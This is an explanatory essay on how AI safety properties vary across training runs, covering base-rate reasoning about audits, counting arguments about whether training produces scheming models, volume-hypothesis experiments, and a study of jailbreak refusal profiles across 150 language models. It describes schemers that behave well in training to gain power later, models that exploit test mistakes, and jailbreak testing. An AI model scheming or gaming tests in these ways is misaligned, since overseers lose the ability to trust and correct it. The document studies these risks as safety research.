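Even a typical network can fail on rare inputs. A model among the 99% that refuse almost every dangerous request may still comply with one in a million, or about ten times a year if it receives ten million such requests annually. The property P that a safety team cares about is therefore closer to "causes no serious harm in a year of use" than to "refuses a typical request", and far fewer networks may have it.

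Users do not choose their prompts at random, either. Lazarovici points out that the bull's-eye takes up only a small part of a dartboard, but how often a player hits it depends on the player's skill and intentions. Someone searching for a jailbreak is deliberately looking for exceptions, so an average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how long the search will take.

### Released models are not plain draws

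Developers often compare several candidate models and release the one that performs best. Suppose 2% of runs have some flaw. If the flaw does not affect the comparison, the released model has a 2% chance of having it. But some flaws, such as a habit of exploiting mistakes in the tests, improve test scores. If flawed models always outscore sound ones, the best of ten candidates is flawed whenever any of the ten is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Selecting for safety could reduce the risk in the same way, provided the safety tests detect the flaw.

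Most of a language model's training is pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a developer post-trains one pretrained model ten times and tests all ten copies, it has sampled ten post-training runs but only one pretraining run. The copies can share a weakness that most models from other pretraining runs would lack. Chang and colleagues found that nearly the same jailbreaks worked on all such copies, while the jailbreaks that worked on models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differed noticeably.

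One can repair the third premise by letting μ describe the whole procedure, from the random starting weights through selection and patching to the released model. This is the correct ensemble, but it is very hard to study. A developer typically uses a procedure for one flagship model and then changes the data, the architecture or the post-training for the next. Statistics from earlier models apply to the new one only if these changes do not affect the property in question, and whether they do is often what the developer wants to find out.

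### What counts as knowing nothing special

An example from Wilhelm shows why his rule refers to total evidence. Amber, a scientist, knows that gases typically spread out. A colleague tells her that he has carefully prepared a particular gas so that it will not. Amber still knows the general fact, but she should not expect this gas to spread, because it does not spread in any of the possibilities compatible with all her evidence.

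A developer always has particular evidence of this kind, including test results, training logs and, most importantly, the weights. Together with the inputs and the software, the weights determine how likely every reply is. The ensemble compatible with these weights therefore contains only one network, which either has P or does not. The probability of 1 − ε is useful only because people cannot work out from the weights whether the network has P.

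The fourth premise therefore describes the current state of research as much as the network. It weakens whenever researchers find something relevant with an interpretability tool, and a developer should not treat it as satisfied just because nobody has looked.

### No network is typical in every respect

Suppose a network has 500 independent features, each of which is typical in 99% of networks. The probability that a given network is typical in all 500 is

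0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

so under 1% of networks are typical in every respect. The average network has five atypical features.

Crane and Wilhelm point out that if "p and q" is typical, then so is each part, but p and q can each be typical when "p and q" is not. Wilhelm discusses the extreme case, a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. It is typical for any given ticket to lose, but one is certain to win. He concludes that we may believe of each ticket that it will lose without having to believe that they all will.

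The features of real networks are not independent, so the share of networks that are typical in every feature depends on how much the exceptions overlap. If the same 1% of networks are atypical in every feature, 99% are typical in all of them. In the worst case, the exceptions for different features do not overlap, and 100 features are enough to make every network atypical in one of them. To guarantee that 99% of networks are typical in all 500 features, whatever the dependence, each feature must be typical in 99.998% of networks.

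Lazarovici accepts that every possible world is atypical if described finely enough. He proposes looking for an explanation only where a typical outcome was possible. A dart's exact position, for instance, needs no special explanation because it would have been improbable wherever the dart landed. This criterion rules out many spurious surprises, but not the five atypical features above, because each of them could have been typical.

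In a safety case, showing that each of hundreds of dangerous properties is absent from 99% of networks does not show that most networks are free of all of them. Similarly, a researcher who compares one model with an ensemble on 500 measures should expect several unusual results even if nothing is wrong.

### From a prior to an updated probability

When the premises hold, the argument gives us a prior, the probability to assign to P before examining the network, but not a mechanism. If 98% of runs lack some flaw, we can give this model a 98% chance of lacking it without learning which weights would produce the flaw, what would trigger it or how to remove it.

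A prior helps us interpret a test. Suppose 2% of runs have the flaw, and an audit catches 80% of flawed models but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are flawed, and the audit catches 160 of them and misses 40. It wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 sound models and passes the other 9,310.

The audit passes 9,350 models, 40 of which are flawed, so passing lowers the probability of a flaw from 2% to 0.4%. It flags 650 models, 160 of which are flawed, so being flagged raises the probability to only 25%, even though the audit is right about most models.

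The same audit result means something quite different under another prior:

| Share of runs with the flaw | Probability after a clean audit | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

The probability that the released model is flawed also depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer discards the flagged model and trains new ones from fresh seeds until one passes, the released model has a 0.4% chance of being flawed. If it instead trains the flagged model further until it passes, the training may remove the flaw or only the signs that the audit detects. In the second case, the probability of a flaw is still 25%, even though the model passed its latest audit.

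Repeating an audit helps only to the extent that its errors are independent. Two independent clean audits would lower the probability from 2% to 0.09%. But if the audit always misses a certain kind of flaw, a second clean result is no further evidence that such a flaw is absent.

### How anyone could know the 2%

Field theory can supply a prior for observables it can calculate, such as the spread of predictions in very wide networks. It has no comparable result for a learned goal or a hidden flaw in a language model. For traits like these, the remaining option is to train many models and count how many have the trait.

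Suppose a developer trains n models from independent seeds and none has the flaw. The usual 95% upper bound on the flaw rate p is the value at which this much luck would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If three runs are all sound, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of flawed runs is 63%, because at that rate three sound runs in a row would still happen one time in twenty. With ten runs, all sound, the bound is 26%, and bringing it below 2% takes 149 sound runs with no flawed ones.

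Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Chang and colleagues' largest models have about a billion parameters, and their pretraining used 100 billion tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 700 billion tokens and about 3 × 10²² operations. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour, each run would take about 20,000 hours and cost about $40,000.

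| Runs, all without the flaw | 95% upper bound on the flaw rate | Pretraining cost at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $40,000 |
| 3 | 63% | $120,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $410,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $2.4 million |
| 149 | 2% | $6.1 million |

A large company could easily afford the training runs in the last row. But if a flagship model costs $100 million to train, 149 runs would cost about $15 billion, and nobody will spend that to estimate one flaw rate.

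These bounds also assume that the developer can tell for certain whether each model is flawed. If the audit catches only 80% of flawed models, ten clean audits give a bound of 32% instead of 26%. Both figures are upper bounds rather than best guesses. For someone who initially considers every flaw rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the probability that the next run is flawed is 1/(n + 2) after n sound runs, which is 20% after three runs and 8% after ten. With so few runs, this estimate still depends heavily on the initial assumption.

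Pooling different kinds of training run gives tighter bounds, but those bounds apply to a different ensemble. Chang and colleagues tested models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds each. If a flaw were absent from all 75 pretraining runs, the upper bound on its average rate across the recipes would be 3.9%. For any single recipe, the bound from its own three runs would still be 63%, and one recipe could produce the flaw in half of its runs without raising the average above 2%.

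Developers can also train many small models and extrapolate to a large one. This takes much less compute, but it requires the flaw rate to change predictably with size, which it may not. In one setting of Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiments, a minority of the six-layer models learned the wrong rule, which even a very large ensemble of three-layer models would not have revealed.

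## Counting arguments about learned goals

No developer has trained enough large models to find out how often training produces a dangerous goal. Some alignment researchers have tried to count the possible goals instead. They argue that if most of the goals that would make a capable model behave well in training are bad, training will probably produce a model with a bad goal. This is a typicality argument about an ensemble that nobody has sampled, so its conclusion depends on how one counts the goals.

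### Carlsmith's argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the argument in detail. It defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. One model's goal might be to collect gold coins, another's to get the reward, and a third's to make as many paperclips as possible over all time. If the third model understands that poor performance would lead the developers to change its goal, it will collect coins too while it waits to gain power, and all three models will earn the same reward.

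The counting argument has four steps:

1. To score well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because power would help with nearly all of them.
3. Among the models that score well, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

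Counting arguments can easily fail to account for the power of selection. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build cars. Carlsmith's version accounts for some selection, since it counts only models that score well.

The strict version of the argument treats every model that scores well as equally likely. Carlsmith is reluctant to rely on it, because training may favour one class of models over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a customer who prefers Mexican food will probably still eat at a Mexican restaurant.

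Even an enormous ratio of scheming goals to other goals might not matter much. Suppose it were 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a figure Carlsmith invents for illustration. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. But this works only if something in training favours non-schemers, and reward alone may not, because both kinds of model earn high reward. Carlsmith suggests that training could favour non-schemers because a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out when to deceive.

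Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. Carlsmith takes less seriously the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals lead to it. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

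### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network matches its training data but fails on new data. To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by the parody's logic we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

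Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions agree with all the training examples. Nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong, but real networks learn to add. Networks can overfit, though. When researchers rewarded image classifiers for misclassifying a separate set of images, the classifiers still matched their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

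Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

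In the discussion below that post, a defender of counting replies that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author answers with an example from biology. Of all the genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, but evolution has made legs common among intelligent animals. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but thinks it gets weaker as the counted set becomes less like the process that produces real systems.

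Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't support such a low number, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They also give other reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming.

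### Functions, programs and goals

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody is wrong to count functions instead of programs, since many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose a program fills 8 million bits of memory. If it stores its training data in a table that takes up half the memory, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are about 2^(4,000,000) such programs. A simple rule that needs only 8,000 bits leaves 7,992,000 bits free. Far more programs therefore implement the simple rule, so counting programs predicts generalization.

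Counting programs might also rescue the argument for scheming. Steven Byrnes, in a later comment on the essay, points out that a simple specification leaves many bits free, so counting and simplicity are two sides of the same argument. Suppose it takes g bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer can leave those bits arbitrary, because almost any goal will do, but it may need c extra bits for the machinery of scheming. Schemers then outnumber models with the intended goal by a factor of

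2^(g−c).

If g is 40 and c is 20, there are about a million schemers for every model with the intended goal, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio. Nobody has measured either number for a real network. Byrnes argues that c is small for a powerful AI, which must be able to plan and deceive anyway, but accepts that the extra computation counts somewhat against scheming. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning counts against scheming more than the simpler goal counts in its favor.

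It is also unclear whether programs are a good guide to networks. Hubinger concedes that his side has no airtight proof that deception is likely, and one of the essay's authors sees no reason why conclusions about idealized computers should apply to neural networks.

Belrose and Pope doubt that one can count goals. They regard a goal as a convenient summary of many learned habits, not as a separate component that training fills in. If they are right, predicting a model's goals means predicting its behaviour, and networks usually generalize well. One objection is that humans are also made of simpler parts, yet they pursue long-term goals and sometimes deceive their supervisors.

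An experiment with a video game partly supports both sides. As another commenter on the essay describes it, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to find the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, although countless strange rules would have fitted those games too. Byrnes replies that an agent this simple cannot scheme, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can.

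### Is training like drawing weights at random?

If the right measure is the one that training produces, volume in weight space is a natural candidate. The volume of a function is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. Suppose we repeatedly drew random weights, kept only the networks that fit the training data, and picked one of them at random. Each function that fits the data would then have a probability proportional to its volume, which is the Bayesian posterior introduced earlier. If training behaves roughly the same way, a counting argument should compare the total volume of schemers with that of non-schemers.

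Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this idea on small networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In the main experiment, they used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each list of 100 answers as a function.

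There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such functions. If they were all equally likely, the probability of making at most three errors would be about 10⁻²⁵. The trained networks made fewer than two errors on average.

Almost no random network classifies 10,000 images correctly, so the researchers could not sample the posterior by drawing weights directly. Instead, they used the Gaussian-process description of very wide networks to draw a million functions from the posterior. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both training and posterior sampling, and the two probabilities of a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Other architectures, optimizers and datasets gave broadly similar results.

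The match was much looser when they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones:

| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average error of Bayesian samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of training runs that ended in a function found by both methods | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of Bayesian samples that gave a function found by both methods | 99.96% | 99.3% |

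With random labels, training still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but three quarters of runs ended at other functions. Mingard and colleagues explain this by how widely the functions' volumes vary. When one function has a vastly larger volume than another, training will probably also reach it from more starting weights. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so other influences on training can determine the outcome.

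Even with correct labels, about 23,000 of the million training runs ended in a function that never appeared among the million Bayesian samples. These runs have little effect on the average error, but a safety team may care most about an outcome that occurs in 2% of runs.

The test also could not distinguish two networks that gave the same 100 answers, however differently they behaved on other inputs. Using a larger test set is difficult because doubling its size roughly squares the number of samples needed. A skilled schemer behaves like a well-intentioned model on ordinary tests, so this kind of experiment would count the two as the same function.

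### Networks that fit by chance

Researchers can also test the volume hypothesis, the idea that volume explains generalization, without gradient descent. In "guess and check", they draw random weights until a network fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, report that Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2022, found that such networks generalized about as well as trained ones on very simple tasks.

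Later results are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model that multiplies a network's weight matrices together to reconstruct a matrix from some of its entries. The paper proves that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, in a setting where gradient descent provably does better. But it proves that guess and check improves with depth.

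The amount of training data matters too. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier experiments with conflicting results had used datasets of different sizes. To study sizes in between, they estimated how many binary networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using an algorithm from physics that counts the states of a system, including very rare ones. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had likewise found a closer match with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

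Language models train on a great deal of data, which favours the volume hypothesis, but they are also very wide, which counts against it in matrix factorization. All of these experiments measure accuracy on a test set, and none measures the volumes of two goals that would lead to the same answers.

### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a region around a particular network's trained weights. (Nora Belrose is also an author of the essay on counting arguments.) They start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities differ from the original by more than a small average amount, then record the distance r. They repeat this for many directions. For a network with N weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^N.

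Because N is so large, a few directions dominate the average. With 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger counts about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the directions with the largest r. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use information from training to sample more often in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the network. This raises the estimates considerably, though they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

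For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random draw from the initial distribution would land in this region is about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or a factor of about 10¹² for each weight.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers, one of them "poisoned" with a training penalty that made it generalize badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured volume using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. This is encouraging for safety, because a measurement of the weights distinguished two networks that ordinary tests on those images could not tell apart. They hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming. But they knew which network was poisoned, and for much of training it had the larger volume.

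Volume estimates are still far from settling the counting argument. An error of one part in a million in the exponent for Pythia changes the volume by a factor of 10³⁶⁰. A fair comparison would also need the total volumes of schemers and non-schemers, not the volume around one example of each. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly argues about generalization that a kind of solution can occupy a large total volume even if each solution occupies very little, provided there are enough of them.

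### Path dependence

Even exact volumes would not predict the outcome if it depends on the path training takes. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at a random value between 0 and 10. The loss is zero when w is between 0 and 0.1, where the network follows rule B, and when w is between 6 and 8, where it follows rule A. Between these ranges, the loss rises to a peak at w = 5.

Rule A occupies 20 times as much volume as rule B, so guess and check finds it about 95% of the time. Gradient descent instead moves downhill from its starting point. Runs that start below 5 end at rule B and those that start above 5 end at rule A, so gradient descent reaches each rule half the time. How often it reaches a rule depends on the volume of starting weights that lead there, called the rule's basin of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose suggest trying to measure this volume directly, since it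 corresponds almost exactly to the probability that training produces a given behaviour.

They think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which distorts the distribution within each valley. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending up in a valley is proportional to the volume of its whole basin of attraction. The example above fits this weaker version, since each basin covers half of the starting range. But if only the weaker version holds, counting the networks that fit the data is not enough, because most of a basin can be networks that don't yet fit the data. The path training takes may matter less in real networks, whose millions of dimensions may offer many more ways around a peak.

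Differences between runs do not by themselves show path dependence, because even a perfect Bayesian sampler could draw different functions on different runs. Carlsmith therefore separates the effect of random starting weights from the effect of having to build a model step by step. Evolution illustrates the second effect, since it may be unable to reach some useful designs, such as wheels, through small improvements. For AI models, he takes the influence of the order of training tasks, possibly including the order of pretraining and fine-tuning, as evidence that the path matters.

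Scheming could arise in a path-dependent way. A model might happen to acquire a long-term goal early in training, then learn enough about its training to protect that goal. It may then start to behave perfectly, so that further training would change it little. Small differences early in training would therefore have lasting effects, as they did when neurons specialized in the student networks described earlier.

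Counting can also matter if a model has an imperfect goal when it first becomes able to scheme, and training then moves it to the nearest goal that earns full reward. If scheming goals are very common, one of them may well be the nearest. But earlier training will already have moved the model towards the intended goal, which may therefore be closer than any scheming goal. Carlsmith leaves the question open, though he guesses that the path training takes does matter and that this makes scheming more likely.

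Experts still disagree about how much volume explains. In a 2026 discussion below the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one researcher predicted that posterior probabilities would govern the results of SGD "to a significant degree", but said this still had to be shown. Another called SGD "a meaningfully different thing" from Bayesian learning.

### If every premise held

Suppose researchers established that training selects each kind of network with probability proportional to the volume it occupies in parameter space, and that schemers occupy half the volume of all the networks that score well. A developer that has trained one model should then give it a 50% chance of being a schemer before examining it. Good behaviour on ordinary tests would barely change this estimate, because schemers and non-schemers would both behave well.

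An audit of the model's internals could change the estimated probability of scheming. If the audit from the previous section worked equally well on schemers, an alarm would raise that probability from 50% to 94%, and a clean result would lower it to 17%. If the starting probability were Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, scheming would still be very unlikely after an alarm.

The count would give the developer much less information about a scheming model's goal than about whether the model is a schemer. If schemers were spread evenly over a million goals, the developer could be confident that the model was a schemer and still have only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing its goal.

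## How safety behaviour varies between training runs

Refusals give the most direct evidence on how much an alignment-relevant property varies between training runs that follow the same recipe. They are easy to test for, whereas no one can yet reliably test whether a model is a schemer. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published the first experiment to compare refusals across whole pretraining runs.

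### An experiment with 150 models

The experiment started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on 25 data recipes. The recipes differ in their source texts and in how the developers filtered and mixed them. For each recipe, the collection includes three 1-billion-parameter models, each pretrained with a different seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 models twice on the same safety data, changing only the order of the examples.

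They then gave all 150 models the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 replies to each prompt from each model, and used another AI model to classify each reply as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its replies that were not refusals. Its profile is the set of its failure rates on all the prompts, which shows which prompts it tends to fail on. The average of these rates measures how often it fails overall.

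Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. If one model always fails on the first two of four prompts and never on the other two, and a second model does the reverse, both have an overall failure rate of 50%. However, their per-prompt failure rates have a correlation of −1.

### Removing the noise of sampled replies

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped at a rate of 19.4% at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which Chang and colleagues also used. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is 50%, an estimate from 20 replies will typically be off by 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore have slightly different measured profiles.

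Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b).

Here r is the measured correlation between the profiles of models a and b. The reliability ρ of each model is the expected correlation between its profile and a second profile from 20 fresh replies per prompt. To estimate it, they split each prompt's 20 replies into two sets of ten and correlate the two profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability for all 20 replies is 2h/(1 + h).

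For twelve models from the main recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Copies of the same pretrained model had a measured correlation of 0.930, which the formula raises to 0.984. Models from different pretraining runs had a measured correlation of 0.767, which the formula raises only to 0.811. Noise therefore explains most of the difference between copies of one pretrained model but little of the difference between pretraining runs.

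### Where models fail

Over the whole experiment, the corrected correlations and two other comparisons were as follows:

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Chance that a prompt on which one model reliably fails is also one for the other | Prompts on which one model nearly always fails and the other almost never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | About 1 in 240,000 |
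| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 61% | About 1 in 480 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | About 1 in 260 |

"Reliably" means at least nine times in ten, and "almost never" means at most one time in ten. Even copies of one pretrained model have only 75% of reliable failures in common, partly because sampling noise can move a measured rate across the 90% threshold.

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. A developer that pretrains a second model on the same data can therefore expect its failures to differ from the first model's almost as much as if it had used different data.

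The differences are large enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained copy from each of the 75 runs and compared its profile with those of the 75 other copies. The best match came from the same run every time, and still did 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. For models from unseen pretraining runs, they identified the recipe of 24 out of 50, compared with two expected from guessing.

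Still, a correlation of 0.811 is high, and the same prompts tend to be much harder to refuse than others for nearly every model. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run of the same recipe failed 93% as often, and a model from another recipe 92% as often. The differences between runs therefore matter little to someone looking for a jailbreak that will probably work on an unseen model. They matter more to a safety team listing one model's weak points, because a typical pair of runs from the same recipe disagrees almost completely on about seven of the 3,212 prompts.

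Much of the agreement between runs comes from features that make a prompt hard for any model. Some prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. For these, Chang and colleagues estimated the separate effects of each request and each template and subtracted them. The remainder had a correlation of 0.946 between copies of one pretrained model, but only 0.421 between runs of one recipe. Testing one run is therefore a good guide to which requests and templates are dangerous in general, but a much poorer guide to which combinations will succeed on the next run.

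### Checking the judge

The judge caught almost all the real failures but also labelled many refusals as failures. Two of the researchers labelled 400 replies by hand without seeing the judge's decisions. After adjusting for how they had chosen the replies, they counted about 30% as failures, while the judge counted 55%. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the average failure rate over the 150 models from 53% to 28%.

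These errors could also have inflated the correlation between copies of one pretrained model, because such copies often write nearly identical replies, and a judge that mislabels one will probably mislabel the other. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled another 1,200 replies, from four models. With the human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher within a pretraining run than between runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With the judge's labels on the same replies, the difference was 0.203. The difference is probably real, but its size is less certain than it appears from the figures for all 150 models.

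### How often models fail

The recipe matters more for the overall failure rate. It accounts for 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates use the main judge's verdicts, corrected for its errors.

One can divide the differences between profiles in the same way. If all profiles vary equally across prompts, the corrected correlation between two models is the share of this variation that they have in common. Models from different recipes have 77.9% in common. A shared recipe adds 3.2 points, a shared pretraining run adds 17.3, and the post-training seed accounts for the last 1.6. The recipe therefore explains 3.2 of the 22.1 points that distinguish models, or about 14%. The same calculation works for a second judge, and for harmless prompts, where the overall rate is the share of replies that do not refuse:

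| Prompts and judge | What differs between models | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main judge | How often they fail | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Jailbreaks, main judge | Where they fail | 14% | 78% | 7% |
| Jailbreaks, second judge | How often they fail | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Jailbreaks, second judge | Where they fail | 14% | 78% | 7% |
| Harmless prompts, main judge | How often they answer | 12% | 72% | 16% |
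| Harmless prompts, main judge | Which ones they answer | 15% | 77% | 8% |

On jailbreaks, the recipe predicts how often a model fails better than it predicts which prompts it fails on. This holds with both judges, but the difference is much smaller with the second. The shares for the overall rate are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe's 49%, and Chang and colleagues do not claim that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run. On harmless prompts, the recipe no longer predicts the overall rate better than the pattern across prompts. How often a model needlessly refuses depends mostly on its pretraining run, at least for these recipes.

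Two models trained with the same recipe usually have similar overall failure rates. On the main judge's uncorrected scale, where the average rate is 53%, a single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 percentage points. Sampling noise contributes only 0.15 points of this, so more prompts or replies would hardly improve the estimate of the recipe's average.

An error of 3.4 points is small enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but it is as large as the typical difference between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the six-model averages 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs reduces the typical error to 2.0 points, and by their formula, twelve would reduce it to 1 point. Post-training a single pretrained model many times cannot reduce the error below about 2.7 points.

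All of these models fail often. If a commercial model fails on one jailbreak attempt in 10,000, its failure rate could vary much more between runs, in relative terms, because small differences in a safety margin have a large effect on rare failures.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

The seed determines little of a model's profile, as the same-seed reruns mentioned earlier show. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one 1-billion-parameter model twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After post-training, the profiles of models from the three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844. In the same comparison, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one pretrained model. Sharing a seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between runs with different seeds and copies of one run.

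The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because they round as they go, the totals differ slightly. In short test runs with the same seed, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts per million after one training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. After all 69,369 steps of the first full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Training magnified a tiny difference, as it did when the neurons of the student networks specialized. The rerun's loss on new text, the ordinary measure of progress, did not show this divergence, because it stayed close to that of the original runs throughout.

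Two further runs combined the starting weights of one original run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 between runs that shared only their data order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. With only four pretraining runs in this comparison, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that either the starting weights or the data order determines where a model fails.

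Post-training is far more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work, the corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999. Rounding errors also occur during post-training, but they had almost no effect on which prompts the models refused.

A model's copies therefore share one particular pretraining run. A developer that loses the weights cannot rebuild the same model on ordinary hardware, even with the code, the data and the seed. For theory, this means that an ensemble of training runs with the same starting weights and data order still contains nearly all of the variation in where models fail.

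### Do larger models agree more?

If where a model fails were self-averaging, the difference between runs would vanish as models grew. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on their main recipe with two smaller sizes:

| Parameters | Correlation within a pretraining run | Correlation between runs | Gap | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 | 78% |
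| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 | 49% |

The gap is smallest for the largest models, but this is weak evidence of convergence. The smallest models fail on most prompts, so their failure rates cluster near the maximum, and a given difference between runs lowers the correlation more when the rates span a narrow range. In absolute terms, runs differ more at larger sizes. The variance that Chang and colleagues report at each size implies that the part of the failure rate two runs do not share is typically under 10 percentage points at 150 million parameters and about 15 points at 1 billion.

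The result also depends on the judge. With the second judge, the gap rises from 0.112 at 150 million parameters to 0.147 at 1 billion. Three sizes and three pretraining runs per size are too few to establish a trend in either direction. No one has repeated the experiment with larger models, although it would be feasible. Chang and colleagues note that another group has already pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting weights, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

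For ordinary text prediction, larger models do seem to agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability p(s) for every possible next token s. They measured how far two runs' probabilities p and p′ are apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

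KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_s p(s) log( p(s) / p′(s) ),

which is zero when the two runs make identical predictions. They then averaged it over 4,662 positions and over pairs of runs.

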